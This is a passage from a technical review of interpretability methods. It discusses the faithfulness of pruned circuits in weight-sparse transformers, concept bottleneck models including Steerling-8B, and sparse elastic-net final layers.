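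Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of subnetworks to choose from. Let q be the chance that a subnetwork of a random network works well, and N the number of subnetworks. If we ignore the overlap between subnetworks, the chance that none works is (1 − q)ᴺ. A network with 50 removable weights has about 10¹⁵ subnetworks, so even if q is one in a trillion, about a thousand of them should work.

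These masks kept millions of weights, while a circuit in a weight-sparse language model may have a few dozen nodes, which leaves fewer possible circuits to search. But there are still about 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000.

These results are easy to confuse with Frankle and Carbin's *lottery ticket hypothesis*. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained those again. The remaining subnetwork learned the task well, but its weights changed in the process. In the experiments with masks on random networks, no weight changes, so the choice of which weights to keep produces the behaviour on its own. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task therefore does not prove that training put it there. Cao and colleagues measured this risk for a particular kind of mask and task by repeating their search on a model with reset weights.

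### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Drori cited the random-network results as a reason to doubt the circuits that Gao and colleagues had found in weight-sparse transformers. To test them, Drori trained three sparse models and one dense one, each with two layers, on simple stories. There were three tasks:

- *Pronouns*: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he".
- *Indirect objects*: continue "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her".
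- *Question marks*: end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The pruning method closely followed that of Gao and colleagues, except that it replaced removed activations with zero instead of their mean. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits.

The main result mostly held up. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for pronouns and indirect objects. For question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so this is some evidence that sparse training also leaves fewer parts to interpret. But the models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

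Drori then pruned a sparse model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after a prompt with a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the target word. As one would hope, the ordinary pronoun task needed fewer nodes, about 10, for a similar loss. But a model trained on stories has no reason to continue a sentence this way, so the pruning must have created most of the behaviour on the nonsense task.

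The circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the model. In one pronoun circuit, a single attention head carries the information about the name. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so even an average over the whole prompt depends on the name. Someone reading this circuit would miss the step in which the model selects the name.

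Pruning changed the meaning of other nodes. One node in a question-mark circuit was negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences, and the circuit used it to choose the punctuation. In the full model, the node's value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. In an indirect-object circuit, one node's value at the last token indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model its value there did not depend on that name.

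Another of Drori's examples is less convincing. In it, a node was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned circuit. If the node was near zero on the other gender in each case, male names gave the higher value both times, so pruning may only have shifted the node's values without changing what they distinguish.

### Two rules that fit the same prompts

Drori's indirect-object prompts for pruning always contained one male and one female name. Two rules solve all such prompts, but they disagree when both names have the same gender:

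| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on this model, with different random starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed the wrong rule.

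The model may contain traces of both rules, which would help explain why it does somewhat worse on same-gender prompts. In that case these circuits would be real but minor parts of the model's computation. They would still be wrong as explanations, because they predict failure where the model usually succeeds. The loss on the original prompts does not reveal this mismatch.

### Parts that cancel

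A circuit can do well without parts that the model uses if the effects of those parts cancel. Suppose that three parts of a network contribute +3, −3 and +2 to the logit difference, for a total of 2. A circuit that keeps only the last part also gives 2, so it matches the full network when a test removes the other two together. It also passes the usual test of necessity, because removing it from the full network leaves 0. But the first two parts do affect the output, since removing only the first gives −1 and removing only the second gives 5.

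The first two parts may cancel only on the prompts in the test, and a circuit that omits them can't show what happens on other inputs. Leaving them out would do little harm if they cancelled on every possible input.

Pruning can also remove a node that cancels the effect of a node it keeps. Suppose that one node adds 3 to the logit of "is" relative to "when" after a male name and subtracts 3 after a female name, while another node does the reverse. The full model then gives the two words equal logits. If pruning keeps only the first node, the circuit outputs "is" after male names and "when" after female names, as the nonsense task requires. Mean ablation would not prevent this. With equal numbers of male and female names, the second node's mean is 0, so mean ablation is the same as replacing the node with zero.

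In a comment under Drori's post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition reports similar failures in graphs of weight components. The researcher argues that in a large enough graph, a search can produce almost any result with very few nodes by choosing what to remove. Drori's experiments show that such circuits can arise, but they do not measure how much of the nonsense circuit's success comes from cancellation.

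### Weak signals that normalisation amplifies

Another cause is *layer normalisation*, a step in most transformers that rescales a vector to a standard size before the next layer uses it. The smaller the vector's entries, the smaller the number it is divided by. Pruning removes much of what the layers add to the residual stream, and Drori found that this shrank the vector before the final normalisation. The normalisation therefore amplified whatever remained.

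If 20 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, in a vector whose typical entry has size 10, their total of 2 becomes a signal of 0.2 after normalisation. A circuit with only 5 of these nodes writes 0.5. But if pruning has also reduced the typical entry to 1, the signal after normalisation is still 0.5, which is 2.5 times as strong as in the full model. The circuit looks sufficient although it has lost three quarters of the nodes that supported the answer. The scaling that Zhou and colleagues applied to their random networks also made up for lost signal, and the scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the final logits can do the same.

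One remedy is to freeze the normalisation. For each batch of prompts, Drori ran the full model, recorded the numbers by which it divided its vectors, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the 5 nodes would then give a signal of only 0.05, and the circuit would need all 20 nodes to match the model. Consistent with this, freezing made the circuits much larger at the same loss.

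Freezing the normalisation did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the model with 3,072 residual channels, it improved the indirect-object circuits' performance on same-gender prompts. In a smaller model with 1,024 channels, it made performance worse, which surprised Drori. The pruning settings may explain part of the difference. Drori tuned them once for each combination of model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice would have affected every run. Freezing also does not address cancellation or the problem of two rules that agree on all the pruning prompts.

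### Removing random and worst-case subsets

The random masks that Bushnaq and colleagues use to train weight components offer a more direct remedy for cancellation. Instead of always removing everything outside the circuit, the test removes different subsets of it. If the circuit consists only of the part that contributes +2, there are four ways to treat the other two parts:

| Parts left in place | Total | Error | Squared error |
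|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 only | −1 | −3 | 9 |
| +3 only | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The mean squared error is 4.5, although removing both parts together gives an error of 0. Adding just one of the two to the circuit leaves the error at 4.5, because the other is still missing half the time. Only a circuit with all three parts brings the error to 0. A search that minimises this error plus a penalty for each part will therefore keep all three, unless the penalty is more than 2.25 per part.

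Random subsets can still miss the most damaging combinations. With ten such pairs outside the circuit, the mean squared error across random subsets is 45. Removing all the negative parts and keeping all the positive ones gives an error of 30, or 900 when squared, but a random draw produces that selection less than once in a million times. *Adversarial ablation* searches for such selections. It keeps the circuit intact and uses gradient ascent to adjust the masks on the parts outside it, making the loss as high as possible.

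The adversary can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of "The princess lost", after which the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found the circuit of 6 weight components when they used neither random nor adversarial masks, and the circuit of 150 when they used both.

| Treatment of the other components | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 0.895 | 1.000 |
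| Remove random amounts of each | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Search for the most damaging amounts | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Only the adversarial search revealed the problem. The random test did not, because the circuit of six did even better under random masks than when everything else was switched off.

The six components correspond almost exactly to the main parts of the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost". The six components also predicted "her" when the sentence began with "The lady". The small circuit contained real parts of the mechanism, but it was misleading because the rest of the model also mattered.

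The larger circuit does not match the model either. Without an adversary, it gives "her" a probability close to 1, while the model gives it a lower one. The circuit's training rewarded a high probability for that word rather than agreement with the model's probabilities.

In a post announcing this work, Bushnaq and colleagues write that it casts doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. Their examples come from a few prompts in one small model, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The comment on parameter decomposition suggests making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of text, to keep it from exploiting random interference.

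The same comment says that adversarial ablation removes the need to freeze the normalisation. This is plausible because the adversary can restore nodes that make the vector large again without supporting the right answer, and a circuit that depends on amplification would then fail. But the comment gives no measurements, and Drori did not test adversarial ablation on the sparse models.

### Nonsense tasks and held-out prompts

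A nonsense task can serve as a control for any pruning method. This control keeps the trained network and changes the task, whereas Cao and colleagues reset the network's weights and kept the task. If pruning finds an equally small circuit for a behaviour that the model lacks, the size of the original circuit is no evidence that the model uses it. On Drori's pronoun task, the real circuit passed this test because it had 10 nodes, compared with 30 for the nonsense task.

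However, Drori's control leaves part of the original task intact. The model already distinguishes male from female names, so the mask only has to connect this information to two unsuitable words. A stricter control could assign "is" and "when" to individual names at random, so that the mask would also have to create the distinction between the two groups of names.

Training the mask to match the model's output probabilities would rule out the nonsense circuit, since the model does not produce the nonsense answers. But it would not exclude the wrong rule for indirect objects, because both rules give the same pronouns on the prompts Drori used for pruning. A circuit that follows either rule could match the model closely on those prompts.

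The same-gender prompts revealed the wrong rule, so testing on held-out prompts of a different kind is useful. But a researcher has to think of prompts for which the competing explanations predict different outputs, and sometimes none exist. In an online discussion of networks built to imitate a model, Lange gives the example of two systems that multiply perfectly. One uses repeated addition, and the other uses the method taught in schools. Their answers are always the same, so testing a system on new numbers cannot show which method it uses.

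Drori also compared each circuit with the nodes whose individual removal most damaged the full model. Every circuit Drori examined lacked many of the 20 nodes that mattered most by this measure. But the missing nodes were often active almost everywhere and hard to interpret, and Drori suspects that they merely keep activations in their usual range, much as a constant would, so it is unclear whether a good explanation should include them.

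### What the objection means for sparse models

Drori's conclusion is limited to the pruning algorithm. Drori says the experiments provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising, since a sparse model could have a simple mechanism that pruning fails to find. They also do not show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are wrong. Those circuits came from larger code models and used mean ablation, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for pronouns. The unpruned model made the errors that Gao and colleagues predicted on long lists and unmatched brackets, so those errors are hard to dismiss as products of pruning.

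One comment under Drori's post appears to be from one of the original authors. The commenter calls the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning "very crisp" and does not dispute the findings, but reports a different result for ablation, with mean ablation generally giving smaller circuits than zero ablation in "our experiments". The commenter also found the normalisation results surprising and wanted to see the experiments repeated on models trained without layer normalisation.

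Before Drori's experiments, a member of the original team had conceded part of the criticism in the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post acknowledges that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing and predicts that researchers will discover flaws in their measures as they improve. It also says they use weaker tests because every existing method scores zero on the strongest ones, so those tests can't show which method is better.

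Drori proposes finding a strict but achievable measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to optimise for it, and repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models. The sparse models' advantage in circuit size might shrink under such a measure, because results from the nonsense task and the frozen normalisation suggest that some of the smallest circuits are small because of the pruning.

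## How concept bottleneck models work

A concept bottleneck model computes its explanation as a step in its prediction. An encoder g maps the input x to k concept values, and the label predictor f receives only those values, so the prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)). By contrast, researchers look for a circuit after a network has been trained, so they have to ask whether the network really uses it.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its name and present form. It revived an idea that researchers had used in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, and showed how to apply it to ordinary neural networks. One layer gets exactly one neuron for each concept, and an additional loss trains each neuron to match the true value of its concept. The layers up to and including this one become g, and the layers after it become f. Every training example needs labels for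 the concepts as well as the answer, but the trained model predicts the concepts itself.

Koh and colleagues also trained comparison networks that predict both the concepts and the answer but don't compute the answer from the concepts. These networks identified birds more accurately than any of the bottleneck models. But changing one of their concept predictions doesn't change the answer, so the predictions can't explain the answer.

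### Three ways to train the two halves

Let c be the true concept values and y the right answer. L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer. *Independent training* fits each half separately to the true labels:

g minimises L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises L_Y(f(c), y)

In use, f then receives predicted concepts, although it learned from true ones. *Sequential training* fits g in the same way, freezes it, and trains f on its predictions:

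f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

If g often misses hooked beaks, f can learn to give that value less weight. *Joint training* adjusts both halves at once:

f and g minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c)

The weight λ determines how much accuracy on the concepts the model may give up for accuracy on the answer. Suppose that distorting the "red wing" value would lower the task loss by 0.03 and raise the concept loss by 0.5. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, so the distortion lowers the total when λ = 0.01, where the concept term rises by only 0.005, but raises it when λ = 1, where that term rises by 0.5. Setting λ to 0 gives an ordinary network, whose k neurons need not represent the concepts, while a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

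Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most accurate answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 0.01 for birds and 1 for X-rays. These values are not directly comparable, because λ multiplies the loss on 112 yes-or-no predictions for birds and on 10 numerical predictions for X-rays. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values and acknowledges that results depend heavily on the choice of λ.

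### Birds and knee X-rays

The bird dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Its 112 concepts are attributes such as "red wing", which come from 28 broader properties such as wing colour (*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2022). The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes that most photographs of its species had. The other dataset contains 36,369 knee X-rays. The model grades the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, which radiologists scored for each image.

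The X-ray columns below give the root-mean-square error, and the bird columns give the share of wrong predictions:

| Training | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

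Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable to ordinary ones, which is fair for X-rays. There, the bottleneck models did at least as well, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the ordinary network. For birds, however, the joint model made 14% more mistakes than the ordinary network, and the other two bottleneck models made almost 40% more.

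Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives the most accurate answers and independent training the most accurate concepts, while sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. The 2020 results fit this only loosely, since sequential training did as well as joint training on X-ray grades, and joint training had the lowest concept error on birds.

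An ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors in the table come from linear classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained on its activations. On the bird photographs, these classifiers were wrong about three times as often as the bottlenecks. A bottleneck with a 3.4% error rate still gets nearly four attributes wrong per photograph, on average.

A bottleneck can also make a model less dependent on irrelevant clues. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, using one kind of background for each species during training, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models. Many species share an attribute such as a red wing, so the encoder is trained on that attribute against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues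 caution that this advantage might not hold for other concepts or other changes to the images.

### Changing a concept by hand

Suppose a label predictor distinguishes three birds by adding up three concept values, each multiplied by a weight. In a photograph of a red-winged blackbird the wing lies in shadow, and the encoder gives "red wing" 0.1, "black body" 0.9 and "hooked beak" 0.2. A birdwatcher then changes the first value to 1:

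| Species | Weight: red wing | Weight: black body | Weight: hooked beak | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Crow | −2 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Frigatebird | −2 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The blackbird's initial score, for example, is 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.8. The softmax initially gives the crow a probability of 54% and the blackbird 27%. After the correction, the blackbird's probability is 99%. The weights explain this change, because raising "red wing" by 0.9 adds 3.6 to the blackbird's score and subtracts 1.8 from the crow's.

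Some corrections don't change the answer. If the birdwatcher had set only "hooked beak" to 0, the blackbird's score would have risen to 2.2, still below the crow's 2.5.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying values from the datasets' labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, since a person who can see the wing can give its colour in one answer. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random.

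The bird result is optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. Because the labels describe the species rather than the individual bird, each correction also gives the model information about the correct species. They did, however, restrict corrections to attributes visible in the photograph.

Corrections helped most with independent training, where the label predictor f learns from true concept values, so corrected values match its training inputs. A predictor trained on g's outputs may have learned that a red wing usually has a value of 0.7, so a corrected value of 1 would differ from the inputs it was trained on. Corrections to the X-ray concepts also helped less when f was a single linear layer instead of a small network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

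Concept values can also be awkward to replace. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives the encoder's logits, and no fixed logit value means "true". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the logits in the training data for "true" and the 5th for "false". When they passed probabilities to f instead, corrections worked better, but the joint model's error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

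Another option is to round each probability to 0 or 1. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) calls the rounded values *hard* and the unrounded ones *soft*. Hard values are easier to read, but they hide the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which a concept's ambiguity helped predict the answer, and accuracy was 52% with hard values and almost 100% with soft ones.

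An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect is not evidence about causes in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the "swelling" value can make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

### Concepts without hand-made labels

Labelling every training example with dozens of concepts takes a lot of expert work, which Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify as an obstacle to wider use. *Post-hoc bottlenecks* reduce this work by starting from a network that someone has already trained. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations on examples with the concept from those on examples without it. Its weights define a direction vᵢ, and the concept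 value is the projection of the activation h onto that direction:

ĉᵢ = h · vᵢ, where vᵢ has length 1

If h is (3, 1) and the direction for "red wing" is (0.8, 0.6), that concept's value is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. A new label predictor then learns to compute the answer from the concept values.

However, the original training did not encourage the network to represent the concepts separately, so their directions can overlap. If the direction for "black body" is (0, 1), moving the activation one unit along "red wing" also raises "black body" by 0.6. The classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained on ordinary networks also recovered the concepts less accurately than a trained bottleneck did. The explanation describes the new label predictor, which may decide differently from the layers it replaces.

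Post-hoc bottlenecks still need some concept labels to find the directions, as Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues point out in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). The exception is a bottleneck built on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP's text encoder can therefore turn a concept's name directly into a direction.

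*Label-free bottlenecks* use this property to avoid hand labelling. A language model lists concepts that might distinguish the possible answers, and each concept's value is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for the concept's name, as *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes. The similarities can also serve as training labels for a concept layer in another network.

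Moreau and colleagues applied this to news articles with photographs. They asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet for relevant concepts, scored the photographs with CLIP and the text with a similar model for sentences, and added the two scores. Their jointly trained bottleneck assigned 98.1% of the articles to the right newspaper section, compared with 98.5% for a version of CLIP without a bottleneck.

Label-free methods do not ensure that the concept labels are right. A photograph of an eagle may score highly for "hooked beak" even if the beak is hidden, because captions that mention hooked beaks often accompany pictures of eagles. An encoder that reproduces the scores perfectly will reproduce this mistake, and its measured concept error will be zero. Li and Huai address part of the problem by estimating how uncertain a language model's concept labels are and accounting for that uncertainty during training.

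### Letting other information through

A list of concepts may omit something that the answer depends on. A *residual* connection lets this information bypass the bottleneck:

ŷ = f(ĉ) + r(x)

This can restore accuracy, but the concepts no longer determine the answer alone. Suppose r(x) adds 5 to the crow's score in the bird example. After the birdwatcher's correction, the crow scores 5.7 and the blackbird 5.4, so the model still answers "crow". Koh and colleagues anticipated that r may carry its own information about the wing, which the correction doesn't change. Moreau and colleagues describe a method that keeps the residual only during training, so the finished model has to rely on its concepts.

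*Concept embedding models* widen the bottleneck itself. As Parisini and colleagues explain, the encoder computes two vectors for each concept, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent", and a probability ĉᵢ. The label predictor receives the mixture

ĉᵢ·ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ)·ĉᵢ⁻

for every concept. To intervene, a person sets ĉᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training makes random interventions of this kind so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

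These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks, and their developers presented them as a way to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini and colleagues disagree, because they found that the models' accuracy came mainly from leaked information. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry more than whether the concept is present, such as which of two red-winged species the image shows. Setting "red wing" to 1 selects a vector but doesn't control what it contains.

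### Concept layers in language models

Sun and colleagues adapted the label-free approach to text in 2024. They first used RoBERTa-base and GPT-2, two language models with little more than 100 million parameters, to classify texts. Their method has five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model turns every concept and every text into a vector. Their dot product is the concept's score for that text.
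3. A correction sets negative scores to zero, along with the scores of all concepts that ChatGPT listed for a different class.
4. The language model and a new concept layer learn to reproduce the scores.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept values.

The second step saves a great deal of computation. The largest task has 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, so asking a language model about every pair would take about 267 million queries. The embedding model finished in 1.6 hours. The accuracies below are for RoBERTa:

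| Task | Concepts | Without step 3 | With step 3 | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With all five steps, adding the bottleneck barely reduces accuracy. But step 3 uses the correct class to change the concept labels. If a negative review praises the food, the correction sets the label for that concept to zero because the concept is on the list for positive reviews. The concept layer therefore learns partly to predict the class, which may account for some of the improvement, rather than better concept labels.

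Interventions had roughly the intended effect. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices.

Generating text is harder, because the next word depends on much more than a list of topics. Sun and colleagues added a concept layer and a parallel layer of unlabelled neurons to Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The only concepts were the 2 to 14 classes of each dataset. The model could have bypassed these concepts and relied on the unlabelled neurons, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict the concept from those neurons, and trained the neurons to make that prediction impossible.

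The result was tested by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, then letting the model write. The text matched the chosen concept in 76–95% of cases, compared with 21–69% without the additional classifier.

To check whether the bottleneck made the text less fluent, Sun and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more accurately. For Yelp reviews, the bottleneck model's perplexity was 13.0, nearly twice the 6.6 of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B. For encyclopedia topics it was slightly better, at 37.6 against 41.5. Sun and colleagues consider the differences small, since incoherent text can reach about 500. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the model has kept its knowledge or its ability to reason.

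### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs built a language model, Steerling-8B, with a concept layer from the beginning of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts, ranging from "politics" to a particular technique for training neural networks. An automatic system produced these concepts by extracting topics from millions of documents and merging similar ones, and then labelled over a trillion tokens of text. The model also learned about 100,000 further concepts without labels.

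Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of one at a time. Just before the output layer, it divides its final vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Each named concept has its own vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by its concept's predicted probability. û is the same weighted sum for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û. The output layer is linear, so every token's logit is the sum of contributions from each concept and the remainder.

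Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this breakdown is exact. It is exact by the definition of ε, so the three parts add up to h however badly the concepts describe the text. If a logit is 5, the contributions could be 1, 3 and 1, or −10, 2 and 13. In the finished model, the concept layer therefore doesn't restrict the output as a true bottleneck would, and its value as an explanation depends on how small the remainder is.

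Training encourages the model to use the concepts in two ways. It randomly removes ε, so the model sometimes has to predict without it. It also replaces the predicted named concepts with the true labels, always at first and eventually half the time. Training therefore begins much like Koh and colleagues' independent procedure and moves towards the joint one.

Concepts accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to the output, by the researchers' measure. This figure adds the sizes of the contributions regardless of sign and includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could explain with the 33,000 names. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that removing ε from the trained model had little effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models without ε, performance fell enough that they decided to keep it.

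The concept layer contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained series of smaller models with and without it. The largest took up to about a thousand times as much computation to train as the smallest. The researchers conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. In a 2026 summary, also titled *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs reports that loss falls at the same rate with and without the layer.

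In the curves fitted to the diffusion models, loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.053 without the concept layer and −0.072 with it. The researchers suspect the steeper decline is misleading, because the layer takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models and makes them unusually inefficient. The results are evidence against a growing penalty, but the size of the penalty in large models remains uncertain.

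Guide Labs also compared Steerling with six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, released between 2023 and early 2025. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while the others averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 and used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling beat only two of the three models that used about twice as much, although the summary describes it as ahead of models with comparable amounts of computation. The third, LLaDA 8B, is also a diffusion model and averaged 61.8. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate any loss of performance caused by the concept layer.

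A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concept values to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Changing a concept value in the last step does change the logits, because the output layer adds up the concepts' contributions. However, the concept layer comes after all the transformer's other layers, so most of the computation has already happened and the concepts don't explain it. Madsen and colleagues likewise say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

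The researchers also tested whether concepts could steer the text. They took a version of the model from late in the first training phase and added the vectors of 72 randomly chosen concepts to its activations. A language model then rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it was written, each from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. They think this happened because the model had never encountered such changes in training, so they included steering in the next training phase.

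## Limiting how many concepts each prediction uses

A prediction that adds up hundreds of concepts is hard to read, even if every concept in the bottleneck has a name. The label predictor for Koh and colleagues' bird model needs up to 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, one for each pair of concept and species. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gives an example from LaBo, a 2023 bottleneck whose concepts come from a language model. For one photograph of a bird, the five largest contributions to the predicted species were 0.02 each, while all the other concepts together contributed 41.25. A list of the top five would therefore account for about 0.2% of the score.

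Deleting the smaller weights after training doesn't help, because the model relies on them. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species, 81% of predictions changed for LaBo and 49% for LF-CBM, the original label-free bottleneck. Getting a short explanation that is also accurate requires training the label predictor with few weights from the start.

### The elastic net

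The usual method is the *elastic net*, which minimises

classification loss + λ · [ α · Σ|w| + (1 − α) · ½ · Σw² ]

where the sums run over all the label predictor's weights. The first penalty is the L1 penalty and the second is a squared penalty. A typical α is 0.99, so L1 dominates. The concept values are first rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise a concept with large values could have the same effect with a small weight and a small penalty.

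L1 can make a weight exactly zero because it pulls equally hard on weights of every size. The pull of a squared penalty is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks and never quite removes it. Suppose the concepts are uncorrelated, the loss is a squared error, and the best weight without a penalty is b. The squared penalty alone changes the weight to b/(1 + λ). The L1 penalty alone moves it towards zero by λ, and sets it to zero if b is no larger than λ in absolute value. For three concepts this gives:

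| λ | "Red wing" | "Black body" | "Hooked beak" | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A squared penalty would keep all three weights nonzero at λ = 0.8, with values of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.03. A drawback of L1 is that it also shrinks the weights of useful concepts. In the table, "red wing" is the most useful concept, but it has lost half its weight at λ = 0.4. The L0 penalty on gates does not shrink weights in this way.

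The small squared term matters when concepts overlap. If "red wing" and "red shoulder" always have the same value, the L1 penalty is the same for a weight of 0.6 on one of them as for 0.3 on each, so how the weight is divided is arbitrary. The squared term is smaller when the weight is split between them.

The solutions for all values of λ form the *regularisation path*. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) compute it in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They start at the smallest λ that makes every weight zero and lower it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Concepts that get nonzero weights early are, roughly, the most useful. One can choose any point on the path, and Wong and colleagues took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

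### Sparse final layers on ordinary networks

Wong and colleagues used the elastic net on networks without a concept layer. One was ResNet-50, an image classifier whose final layer combines 2,048 unnamed features to score each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. They replaced only this layer with a sparse one. About 20 features per class were enough for good accuracy, and the sparse layer they chose for further tests scored 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the dense layer. Accuracy fell more for a classifier of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%, but rose from 72.7% to 77.1% for a classifier of insulting comments.

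They then measured how well the ImageNet layers worked with only the ten largest weights for each class, or with only the others:

| Final layer | All features | Ten largest weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

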